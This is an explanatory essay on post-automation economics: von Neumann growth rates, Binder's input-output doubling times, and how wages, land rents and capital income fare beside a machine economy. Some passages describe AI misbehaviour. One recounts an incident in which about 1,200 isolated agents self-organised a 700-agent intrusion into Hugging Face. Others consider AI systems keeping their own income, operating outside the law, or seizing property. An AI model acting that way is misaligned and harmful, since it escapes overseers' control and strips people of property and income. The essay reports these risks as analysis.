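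The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy that builds its own machines can grow. Suppose an economy has 90 machines. Each year, a machine can make either one new machine, which takes a tonne of steel, or two tonnes of steel. The best split is 60 machines making machines and 30 making steel, which gives 60 new machines a year. If a tenth of the old machines wear out each year, the economy grows 57% a year.

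Other splits give slower growth. With 80 machines making machines and 10 making steel, there is only enough steel for 20 new machines, and growth is 12%. An economy with the wrong mix of industries therefore has to correct it before it can grow at full speed.

If each machine needs a robot to operate it, and the robot takes a tenth as much steel and machine time to make as the machine does, growth falls from 57% to about 51%. The robots slow growth only because making them uses steel and machine time that could otherwise go into making more machines.

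### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

Robin Hanson announced the first version of a growth model with intelligent machines in September 1998. According to the abstract of *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, growth rates "could easily rise by an order of magnitude or more". The revised version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, gives the numbers. Its formula for growth is

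growth = (*a* + α × *h* + γ × *p*) / (1 − β − γ).

Here *a* is the growth of general technology (1% a year), *h* is human population growth (1.5%) and *p* is the rate at which computer prices fall (about 35% a year compounded continuously, which halves them every two years). The Greek letters are the weights of human labour (0.25), ordinary capital (0.5) and computers (0.02) in production.

With these values, the world economy grows 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Once it becomes profitable to build machines that can do people's jobs, computers take over labour's weight, so α falls to zero and γ rises to 0.27. The economy then grows 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. If some jobs stay exclusively human and keep a weight of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months.

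Almost all of this acceleration comes from falling computer prices. If they stopped falling, the formula would give growth of only about 4.3% even with intelligent machines, because Hanson assumes diminishing returns to scale, with a doubling of every input raising output by only 71%. In von Neumann's model, doubling every input doubles output, so an economy can keep growing just by copying itself. Hanson chose his assumption to be conservative, and noted that growth theorists often prefer constant or increasing returns.

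He also pointed out that his growth-mode forecasts had predicted a transition to doubling times of one to two years around 2025. That date has passed without such a transition. The forecast no longer supports the model, though the model doesn't depend on the date.

### Binder's calculation

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies von Neumann's idea to American industry. It relies on input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other. The calculation has four steps:

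1. For each of 398 industries, take from the 2017 tables how many dollars of every product it uses up per dollar of output.
2. Add the buildings and equipment each industry needs, and how fast they wear out. Roads, water systems and public power plants count too, which brings the total to about $34 trillion.
3. Replace the workers. Every industry gets computing in proportion to its wage bill, and robots in proportion to the part of it that pays for physical work. A $30,000 robot working almost without a break replaces about four full-time workers. A server with eight AI chips, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130.
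4. Set consumption and foreign trade to zero, and find the mix of industries in which all of them can grow at the same rate.

In symbols, the last step solves

*x* = *A* × *x* + *D* × *x* + *g* × *B* × *x*,

where *x* is the list of industries' outputs. The first term on the right is the materials they use up, the second is the replacement of worn-out capital, and the third is the new capital they need to grow at rate *g*. Only one growth rate is compatible with positive output in every industry, and that is the von Neumann rate.

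The growth rate is 0.56 a year at today's running hours. Binder's rates compound continuously, so output multiplies by about 1.75 each year and doubles in 15 months. The table gives his main results as doubling times in months. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Included in the calculation | Today's running hours | Round-the-clock shifts | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
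| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Doubled capital needs in mining and drilling | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

These figures describe physical output, such as tonnes of steel and numbers of machines. Binder doesn't convert them to GDP, because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse.

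In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from 4.7% of output today to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Robot manufacturing would make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%.

Input-output tables have projected smaller changes well. In 1945 Wassily Leontief, who developed the method, projected American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Nobody has tested the tables on an economy in which machinery's share rises sixteenfold.

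The result extends beyond the United States. Using coarser data and assuming that labour is free, Binder found an average doubling time of 1.3 years across 16 rich countries, with Germany the slowest at 1.8 years. He left out Ireland and Britain because their doubling times, though shorter, were unreliable.

### What changes the doubling time

**Running hours** make a large difference because most factories stand idle for much of the week. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, since robots don't need shifts but machines still need cooling and repairs.

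**Robot and computing costs** matter more than Binder's magazine article suggests. It says that even a tenfold increase would not slow growth significantly. In the original calculation, raising both costs tenfold lengthens the doubling time with round-the-clock shifts from 11 months to 18. Extending the simple pattern in the published rates to a hundredfold increase gives a doubling time of nearly eight years. Robots are unlikely to cost $3 million each, but Binder's estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain comes from a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

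**Delays** slow growth because materials in an unfinished factory produce nothing while the rest of the economy multiplies. At a doubling time of 11 months, the economy doubles more than twice during a two-year wait. The table assumes an average wait of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Materials arrive throughout a project, so their average wait is about half the construction time, and a six-month wait corresponds to a one-year project. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. If the average wait for structures were two years, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.49 a year, and the economy would still double every 17 months.

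**Consumption** has a larger effect than any of these. Binder uses a standard model of saving, in which the best growth rate is (*g* − δ)/η, where δ is how heavily people discount the future and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. His results match a δ of about 10% a year and an η of about 1.5, at which people reinvest between 50% and 60% of net output. Competition could push the reinvested share higher. If two countries started at the same size and could both grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvested everything and the other half, the first would be about twice as large after two years.

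**Minerals** run down slowly, and depletion matters most for copper. The average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%, and halving the grade means processing twice as much rock for the same amount of metal. Binder estimates that copper mines would need about twice as much capital per tonne in an economy five times as large. At ten times the size, ore grades would approach the level at which copper stops forming separate grains and becomes far harder to extract. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and mining is a small part of the economy. Realistic depletion of all metals together lowers the growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77.

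**Oil** is a tighter limit. The world has extracted about half of its recoverable oil. Binder estimates that doubling the economy's capital would use 700 to 1,000 billion of the remaining 1,500 billion barrels, and that a fivefold expansion would need more than remains. Coal could last much longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate.

**Electrification** avoids this problem but slows growth, because solar and nuclear plants need more capital than today's energy system. With round-the-clock shifts and projected 2030 costs, the growth rate is 0.50 using nuclear power and 0.45 using solar power with four hours of battery storage. Binder accepts that four hours is not enough for a reliable supply, so the solar figure is too high.

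The third row of the table is meant to cover both worse ores and the switch away from fossil fuels, but it lowers growth only to 0.70. Starting from 0.45 instead and applying the same delays gives a doubling time of about 1.8 years, or three to four years if half of net output goes to consumption. These seem like better central estimates for a machine economy that stops burning fossil fuels and uses today's methods.

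Better methods would shorten the doubling time. Binder calculates that the American economy's von Neumann rate has more than halved since 1947, because firms replaced workers with expensive machinery. Older methods, which use more labour and less capital, become attractive again once labour is cheap. Robots also need no offices or driver's cabs. With these changes, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. He is less sure of this result, because it combines production methods from different decades that nobody has used together.

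### Seeding a new sector from the old economy

The von Neumann rate describes an economy that already has the right machines. A simpler model, also by Binder, estimates how long a machine sector starting from nothing would take to catch up with the old economy.

Let *K* be the machine sector's capital, which grows at rate *g* because the sector reinvests everything. Let *Y* be the old economy's yearly output, which stays constant, and *i* the fraction of it that investors put into the new sector. Then the capital added each year is

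*gK* + *iY*.

Starting from zero, capital after *t* years is

*K* = (*iY*/*g*) × (*e*^(*gt*) − 1).

If each unit of yearly output takes *c* units of capital, the new sector matches the old one when *K* reaches *cY*. Setting the two equal and solving for time gives

*t* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gc*/*i*).

The United States invests about 13% of GDP in structures, equipment and housing, so investors could divert roughly that much at most. Binder finds that the new sector would catch up in about five years at that rate, and in about twelve if investors diverted only 0.1% of GDP. The table uses a *c* of 3, close to the ratio in today's economy.

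| Machine sector's growth rate | *i* = 13% | *i* = 1% | *i* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 a year | 4.5 years | 8.7 years | 12.5 years |
| 0.3 a year | 6.9 years | 15 years | 23 years |
| 0.1 a year | 12 years | 34 years | 57 years |

In the top row, cutting investment by a factor of 130 adds eight years. When investment is small, halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time required. As with the share formula, the growth rate deserves more attention than the starting size.

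The coexistence period depends even less on investment. At a growth rate of 0.6, the new sector takes 6.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of output if investors divert 13%, and 7.3 years if they divert 0.1%. Reluctant investors would delay the transition by years but hardly slow it once it was under way.

A *c* of 3 is probably too high for the machine sector. A sector that grows at 0.6 by reinvesting all its net output must have a yearly net output equal to 0.6 of its capital, which makes *c* about 1.7. With that value, the top row starts at 3.6 years instead of 4.5. On the other hand, the model wrongly assumes that the old economy can supply whatever the investors want to buy.

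### Why the first doubling is slow

Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods and services but not enough machine tools, metals and robots. Like the workshop with 80 machine makers and 10 steel makers, it would have to change its mix of industries first.

To estimate how long this would take, Binder divides the economy into 71 sectors and solves for the fastest route to the fastest-growing mix. No industry can produce more than its installed capacity allows, and consumption can't fall below today's level. The best plan is to approach the fastest-growing mix early, stay close to it, and turn to other goods only near the end. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip saves time by detouring to a motorway.

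Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the important sectors because they are already large and need a lot of capital to expand. Everything else needs energy, so Binder uses utility output as a measure of the whole economy.

With round-the-clock shifts, half of GDP going to investment and a half-year construction delay, energy output takes 4.3 years to double. The next doubling takes 2.3 years, because by then the economy has most of the industries it needs. At a 30% investment rate, the two doublings take 5.3 and 3.2 years. Raising investment above about 70% hardly helps, because factories can expand only as fast as the capital-goods industries can equip them.

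Scrapping old assets doesn't help much either. Most are in use, and much of the surplus is housing, which can't be used to make steel. Even if builders could recover all the materials, the first doubling would come only a few months sooner.

Shortages would therefore come before abundance. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and he thinks factories might even hire more people during the boom. Total energy output would be a poor early indicator of the takeover. Orders for machine tools would probably be better, since machinery has to expand first.

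These times start on the day machines can do the work. Binder's model leaves out the time firms need to learn to use the machines and investors need to decide, so the real first doubling could easily take longer. But it could take less time if companies had expanded robot and machinery production before that day.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, reach a similar doubling time, but their projection starts with AI systems directing human workers. Davidson and Hadshar think this first stage could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and robot factories copy themselves about once a year. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which machines build things at a very small scale.

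The two projections agree fairly well on the second stage. In Binder's model, the number of robots also doubles about once a year after the transition. It passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both projections estimate how quickly existing kinds of factories could pay for copies of themselves, so they could share the same mistakes.

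The tenfold gain in the first stage is harder to believe. By Binder's figures, running equipment every hour of the week would multiply output per unit of capital by about 2.3. The best tenth of American factories produce at least 50% more than the average factory from the same inputs. Even if every plant achieved both gains in full, output would be only about 3.5 times what it is now. The rest would have to come from better technology or new capital, which takes years to build. But if AI-directed workers did achieve a tenfold gain, the robot economy would start more than three doublings ahead.

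Later stages depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Binder has estimated one physical limit, the time an energy system needs to produce the energy required to build it. For thin solar panels designed to last one year, together with their power lines, storage and the factories that make them, he estimates a minimum doubling time of ten days to a month. This shows only that energy need not prevent very fast growth. Robots and chips have much longer supply chains, and he doesn't calculate a similar limit for them.

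### Objections and replies

Chip-making is the physical limit most likely to be hidden in these averages. One reader of Binder's series doubted that extra spending could expand such a complicated industry quickly, and suggested that chip-making might hold back the fourth doubling even if it didn't hold back the first. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital a machine economy needs, and that a larger industry can make up for long lead times. But he acknowledged that he hadn't examined the question in detail, and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a broader sector.

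Chips could limit the machine economy's growth even if they make up a small share of its costs. If robots can't work without chips and chip output grows only 40% a year, the machine economy will eventually double every two years at best, unless each chip can do more. The world's AI computing capacity now grows about 2.6-fold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold that a growth rate of 0.79 requires. But part of that growth comes from better designs and from production lines that used to make other chips, so it doesn't show how quickly the industry can build new factories.

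**Tasks that resist automation** are a problem if building more machines depends on them. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. He expects the remaining task to be automated by then. Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, so it could take less than a decade. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, Binder assumes that all the freed workers can do the remaining task. If that task were maintaining chip-making equipment and only a tenth of them could learn it, production could grow less than threefold before workers ran short.

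**Lack of demand** seems unlikely to stop the first few doublings of an economy that doubles every year. Many people worry about it when they first hear of such growth, since nobody needs a new car every other day, but most of the output in these projections is machinery for making more machinery, so Ricardo's reply to Malthus applies here too. Binder also estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That leaves over three doublings of useful things to make, though the estimate doesn't cover who could afford them. Rival states might want factories and weapons well beyond that point. Demand could slow later doublings if owners had no rivals and were satisfied with what they had.

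**Regulation** could slow or prevent the build-out. Binder thinks a lasting ban is unlikely because production would move to wherever governments allowed it, and if economies doubled every year, a country two years ahead would produce four times as much as its rival. This argument is persuasive once many countries can build robots and AI chips. Until then, the few countries that control the critical equipment have more power over the build-out than his argument accounts for. Binder himself mentions that the American government placed export controls on an AI model within days of its release.

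The last objection is that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood", as Vasco Grilo commented when introducing a cross-post of the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). Grilo is right, because a von Neumann rate is the maximum growth rate for a given set of production methods. We can't use it to predict whether machines will learn to do the work or whether their owners will choose to reinvest. Binder accepts the point about machines. He writes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, which may be correct but is "a claim about technology rather than economics".

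The calculation is still useful because it separates two disagreements that people often confuse: whether machines will do nearly all work, and whether growth would speed up if they did. Unlike someone who doubts the automation, a person who expects machines to do nearly all work by 2035 but also expects 3% growth in 2050 needs to explain what would stop the machines from being copied.

Binder says nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Energy output might first double about five years after it arrives, so around 2035 or 2055. Construction delays, power sources and realistic investment rates change that date by much less than twenty years.

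## Judging how the human economy fares beside a machine economy

People could lose most of their share of world output to a machine economy and still get richer. If output grows fiftyfold while the human share falls from 100% to 10%, human income rises fivefold. If output grows only fivefold, the same fall in share halves human income.

Ownership matters more as machines do more of the work. Suppose machines produce 90% of output. If people own the machines, they still receive all the income, though most of it may go to a few owners. If AI systems keep the proceeds and decide how to spend them, people receive only the other 10%, even though GDP could be the same.

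### Wages when machines can do all the work

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which machines can replace workers throughout production. In nearly all of them, output rises sharply and the labour share, the part of total income that people earn by working, falls towards zero. Wages can rise or fall.

If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, an extra worker adds the same amount to output no matter how many machines there are, so wages stagnate. If people and machines differ even slightly in what they do well, wages rise quickly, because machines become plentiful while people stay scarce. A natural resource in fixed supply, such as land, lowers wages in both cases.

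| | No scarce resource | Scarce resource |
|---|---|---|
| Machines are good but imperfect substitutes | Wages rise very fast | Wages rise or fall |
| Machines are perfect substitutes | Wages stagnate | Wages fall towards zero |

These results assume that technical progress improves only the machines. In the undecided case, wages rise under Trammell and Korinek's formula if the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines is below 1 divided by the resource's share of income. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today, so the threshold is more than 20. If the inputs that did not keep up earned a third of income, the threshold would be 3.

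*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds almost the same threshold for wages, 3.03, but finds that the labour share falls at any elasticity above one. Workers' share therefore falls while their pay rises when the elasticity is between one and about three. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the American labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. It estimates that more automation would reduce the share further but raise average wages, though wages in some sectors could fall.

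Wages can also fall even when no resource is scarce, because owners move capital from workers' equipment to better robots. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, owners divide their capital between robots and the tools that people use. If a third of the income in workplaces that employ people goes to the owners of the tools, doubling the robots' efficiency lowers wages by 29%, unless those workplaces become more productive too. Ricardo came to believe that the machinery of his time could lower wages while raising output. According to Krugman, economists still debate whether it did.

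### The cost of replacing a worker

*We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work, given enough computing power. Pay then tends towards the cost of the computing that could replace the worker. If $30,000 of computing a year can do a bookkeeper's job, firms won't pay a bookkeeper more than that for long. They may not pay much less either, because hiring a person frees $30,000 of computing for other uses.

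Some jobs may stay entirely human. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts. Computers eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, but computing may be too valuable to use for supplementary work. People keep those jobs only while they do the work for less than the computing would cost, so having the jobs doesn't protect their pay.

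Total pay therefore has a ceiling, and the labour share shrinks as computing grows. The share can be at most

*H* / (*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the economy's computing power and *H* is the amount needed to replace everyone. Restrepo uses a range of 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second for one human brain. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI capacity in 2025 at about 10^22. If that kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would match the brains of eight billion people between about 2032 and 2039, and the labour share could then be at most half. This is a rough guide, because a job may need far more or less computing than a brain does, and the limit applies only once computers can do all bottleneck work.

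The ceiling is already falling for some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance on tests of maths, science and games falls about 13-fold a year. At that pace, an AI system that does someone's job for $1 million a year would cost $50,000 a year after 14 months. Automating physical work could take much longer to become cheap. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* assumes that moving and handling things takes far more computing than maths does, and finds that people could keep such tasks, and a positive labour share, for a long time. They would keep them permanently only if computing power stopped growing or could never do the work.

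Pay may rise just before it falls. In Restrepo's model, people who do the last tasks that AI can't do may earn a large premium, then lose it suddenly when the software improves. If a shortage of computing power delays automation instead, pay adjusts gradually.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't end up poorer than they were before AI, because they could always set up a zone without it and produce as they used to. He acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the machine economy for land or energy. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, add that he compares full automation with no automation, so workers could still lose if today's partly automated economy became fully automated.

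### When machines bid up the price of land

Imagine an island with 100 people and 100 plots of land, where each robot does the same work as a person. Output is *N*^0.8 × *T*^0.2, where *N* is the total number of people and robots and *T* is the number of plots.

| People and robots | Output | Wage | Rent per plot | Plots one wage can rent | Income of a worker who owns a plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
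| 100 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 631 | 0.50 | 1.26 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 3,981 | 0.32 | 7.96 | 0.04 | 8.3 |

Wages fall by 60% while rents rise fortyfold. If it takes a tenth of a plot to feed one person, a wage no longer covers food once people and robots together number more than 4,000. Yet a worker who owns a plot ends up with eight times the original income. Restrepo likewise argues that even where wages fall, the sum of wages and income from land and other scarce resources rises.

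Land earns 20% of income on this island, which is too high for a modern economy. At 5%, the same hundredfold increase lowers wages by only 21%, and a 26% rise in productivity makes up for it. But general technical progress raises wages and rents by the same percentage, so the amount of land a wage can rent still falls a hundredfold. Landless workers would need progress that specifically lets people grow food or generate power on less land.

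### When AI systems keep the proceeds

In these examples, people own the machines. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) also considers AI systems that control their own income. Companies might give them that control under competitive pressure, or the systems might take it. They could operate as legal persons, use people as fronts, or work outside the law. The effect on the income of a country's residents is the same as if foreigners owned the AI.

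If AI systems respect human property, humans and AIs both accumulate capital in a dual economy. The human side grows more slowly, so its share of the total economy tends towards zero, and the gains from faster growth go to the AI side. Human output can still rise, as farm output did while farming lost share to industry.

The human economy can keep growing like this only if it retains its land, energy and capital. Growiec and colleagues warn that two economies on one planet may conflict over scarce resources. AI systems powerful enough to disregard property rights could then set human incomes at any level, including zero.

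### Firms without people

AI systems could run firms long before they own anything. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model people and AI agents who form competing firms. The three authors, who work at Google DeepMind, separate competence, or skill at tasks, from coordination, or the ability to work well together. More competence raises a firm's output at any size, while better coordination lets it grow larger. In their main example, the most productive size is

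1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1,

where *c* is the average coordination of its members. This gives 6 members when *c* is 0.75 and 57 when *c* is 0.97. Above 1, a bigger firm is always more productive.

The example has twelve human specialists and two human coordinators, and a copy of the AI costs 1 to run. Before AI arrives, specialists earn 4.15 and coordinators earn 2.41. AI of average human ability lowers these earnings to 2.90 and 1.30, but everyone keeps their job. AI that beats every specialist but coordinates no better than before lowers them to 0.39 and 0.48. Once the AI's coordination ability passes 1, a single AI firm takes over the large market. Specialists keep working in a small niche market, and some or all of the coordinators lose their jobs.

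Imas and colleagues argue that poor coordination still holds AI agents back. In some tests they cite, teams of agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks. In others, adding agents reduced performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. They also cite an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents improvised a message board and organised a 700-agent intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They count this as a breakdown because the agents acted on false beliefs instead of doing their assigned tasks. But it also suggests that large groups of agents can already organise themselves for purposes nobody approved.

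Employment may change little before AI-run firms take over. In another example, the AI's coordination improves steadily, and all twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85. AI-only firms then undercut the human ones, and all twelve lose their jobs at once. Imas and colleagues stress that these examples are illustrations, not forecasts. Firms in their model rent their AI, so people could still own the computers and collect the rent.

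### Why the human economy might last

Comparative advantage means that people can find something to sell even if machines are better at everything. Suppose $1 of computing can write 100 pages or guide two tourists, while a person can write ten pages or guide one tourist in a day. The person should guide tourists, but can't earn more than 50 cents a day from it, because a machine can guide a tourist for that price. Comparative advantage therefore sustains the human economy only if people can live on what it would cost to have machines do the same work, or have other income.

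**Demand for human services** could keep pay higher. Trammell and Korinek list childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI as work that customers may want a person to do. They note that people still spend substantial sums on horses and sailboats, long after better substitutes arrived. This depends on customers still preferring people when machines get much better. Restrepo doubts that parents of a sick child would refuse a better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. Customers would also need money, which would increasingly have to come from capital.

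Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect people to earn money by checking AI's work and accepting liability for it. That requires AI to remain unreliable at checking other AI. Checking also requires experience, and Catalini and colleagues warn that automating junior jobs removes the usual way of gaining it.

**Capital income** is the most promising source, but many people own little capital. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth and 42% own no shares. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, and an ordinary house is of little use to a machine economy. Even if people's shares of wealth stayed the same, full automation would raise the Gini coefficient of American incomes from 0.42 to about 0.75, on a scale from 0 (complete equality) to 1.

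Owners who spend part of their returns can lose share while getting richer. If capital earns 30% a year and a household spends a third of that, its holdings grow 38-fold in 20 years, but its share of all capital falls by four-fifths if other owners reinvest everything. Capital income can therefore support most people if they own some capital before wages fall, or if governments spread ownership or tax capital income. Growiec and colleagues expect physical capital, including chips and robots, to eventually earn nearly all income, so a tax on AI software alone would then raise very little.

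### What could undo it

**Competition for land and energy** could make wages too low to live on. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* puts the chance of this at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. (AGI here means AI that can do any job a person can.) These figures are guesses. They also cover only wages, so people could still live well on dividends, state support or charity. The argument assumes that innovation eventually stops making up for the shortage of resources.

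Trammell and Korinek consider a hard resource limit unlikely in the foreseeable future, since the world uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. But energy use could double only about twelve times before it matched that sunlight, and a machine economy that doubled its energy use every year or two could reach that point in 12 to 25 years.

People could **lose bargaining power** when the machine economy no longer needs their work or savings. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) use "automation breakaway" to mean that it no longer needs their savings. Suppose continued automation needs 100 of investment a year. If the owners of capital and AI earn 300 and save 30%, they provide 90, and workers' savings have to cover the other 10. Once the owners earn more than about 333, they can fund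 all the investment themselves.

Thompson and colleagues add that great inequality could give the owners of AI overwhelming political power, and that workers might then receive less than their work is worth. This assumes that political power depends on economic power. It doesn't always, since pensioners in many democracies have considerable influence without working. But those democracies still depend on taxes from people who do work.

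**Insecure property** is the most serious threat, because people would lose capital income as well as wages. Denmark's foragers lost their territory to farmers, even if they considered it theirs. The threat depends on AI systems or their owners becoming strong enough to seize property without any court or government stopping them. AI systems that trade with each other would probably need property rights of their own, but those rights wouldn't have to cover people.

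### Telling a falling share from a falling income

| Measure | Share falls but income holds up | Income falls |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay, adjusted for inflation | Grows more slowly than GDP, or falls less than other income rises | Falls, and other income doesn't replace it |
| Typical income compared with rent, food and energy | Stable or rising | Falling |
| Typical household's income from capital and transfers | Rising enough to replace lost pay | Small or falling |
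| Profits of AI-run firms | People receive them and can spend them | AI systems or a few owners keep them |
| Land and power available to people | Stable or growing | Shrinking |

Average pay among people who still have jobs is a poor measure of how the human economy is doing. If 100 jobs paying 50 become 40 jobs paying 80, average pay rises 60% while total pay falls 36%. Edhan and Hellman show that pay in the surviving jobs can hold steady or rise as total labour income shrinks.

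Inflation figures can mislead too, because cheaper electronics and AI services may offset rising prices for food and housing. Comparing incomes directly with the cost of necessities avoids this problem. Median incomes are better than averages for this comparison, since a few owners can raise the average while most people get poorer.

Shareholder registers are weak evidence that people still control the machines. If an AI-run firm reinvests everything and its shareholders can't replace the management, they may own the firm on paper without ever receiving anything from it. Better evidence would be recent cases of shareholders collecting dividends, selling assets or overruling the AI systems that run the firm.
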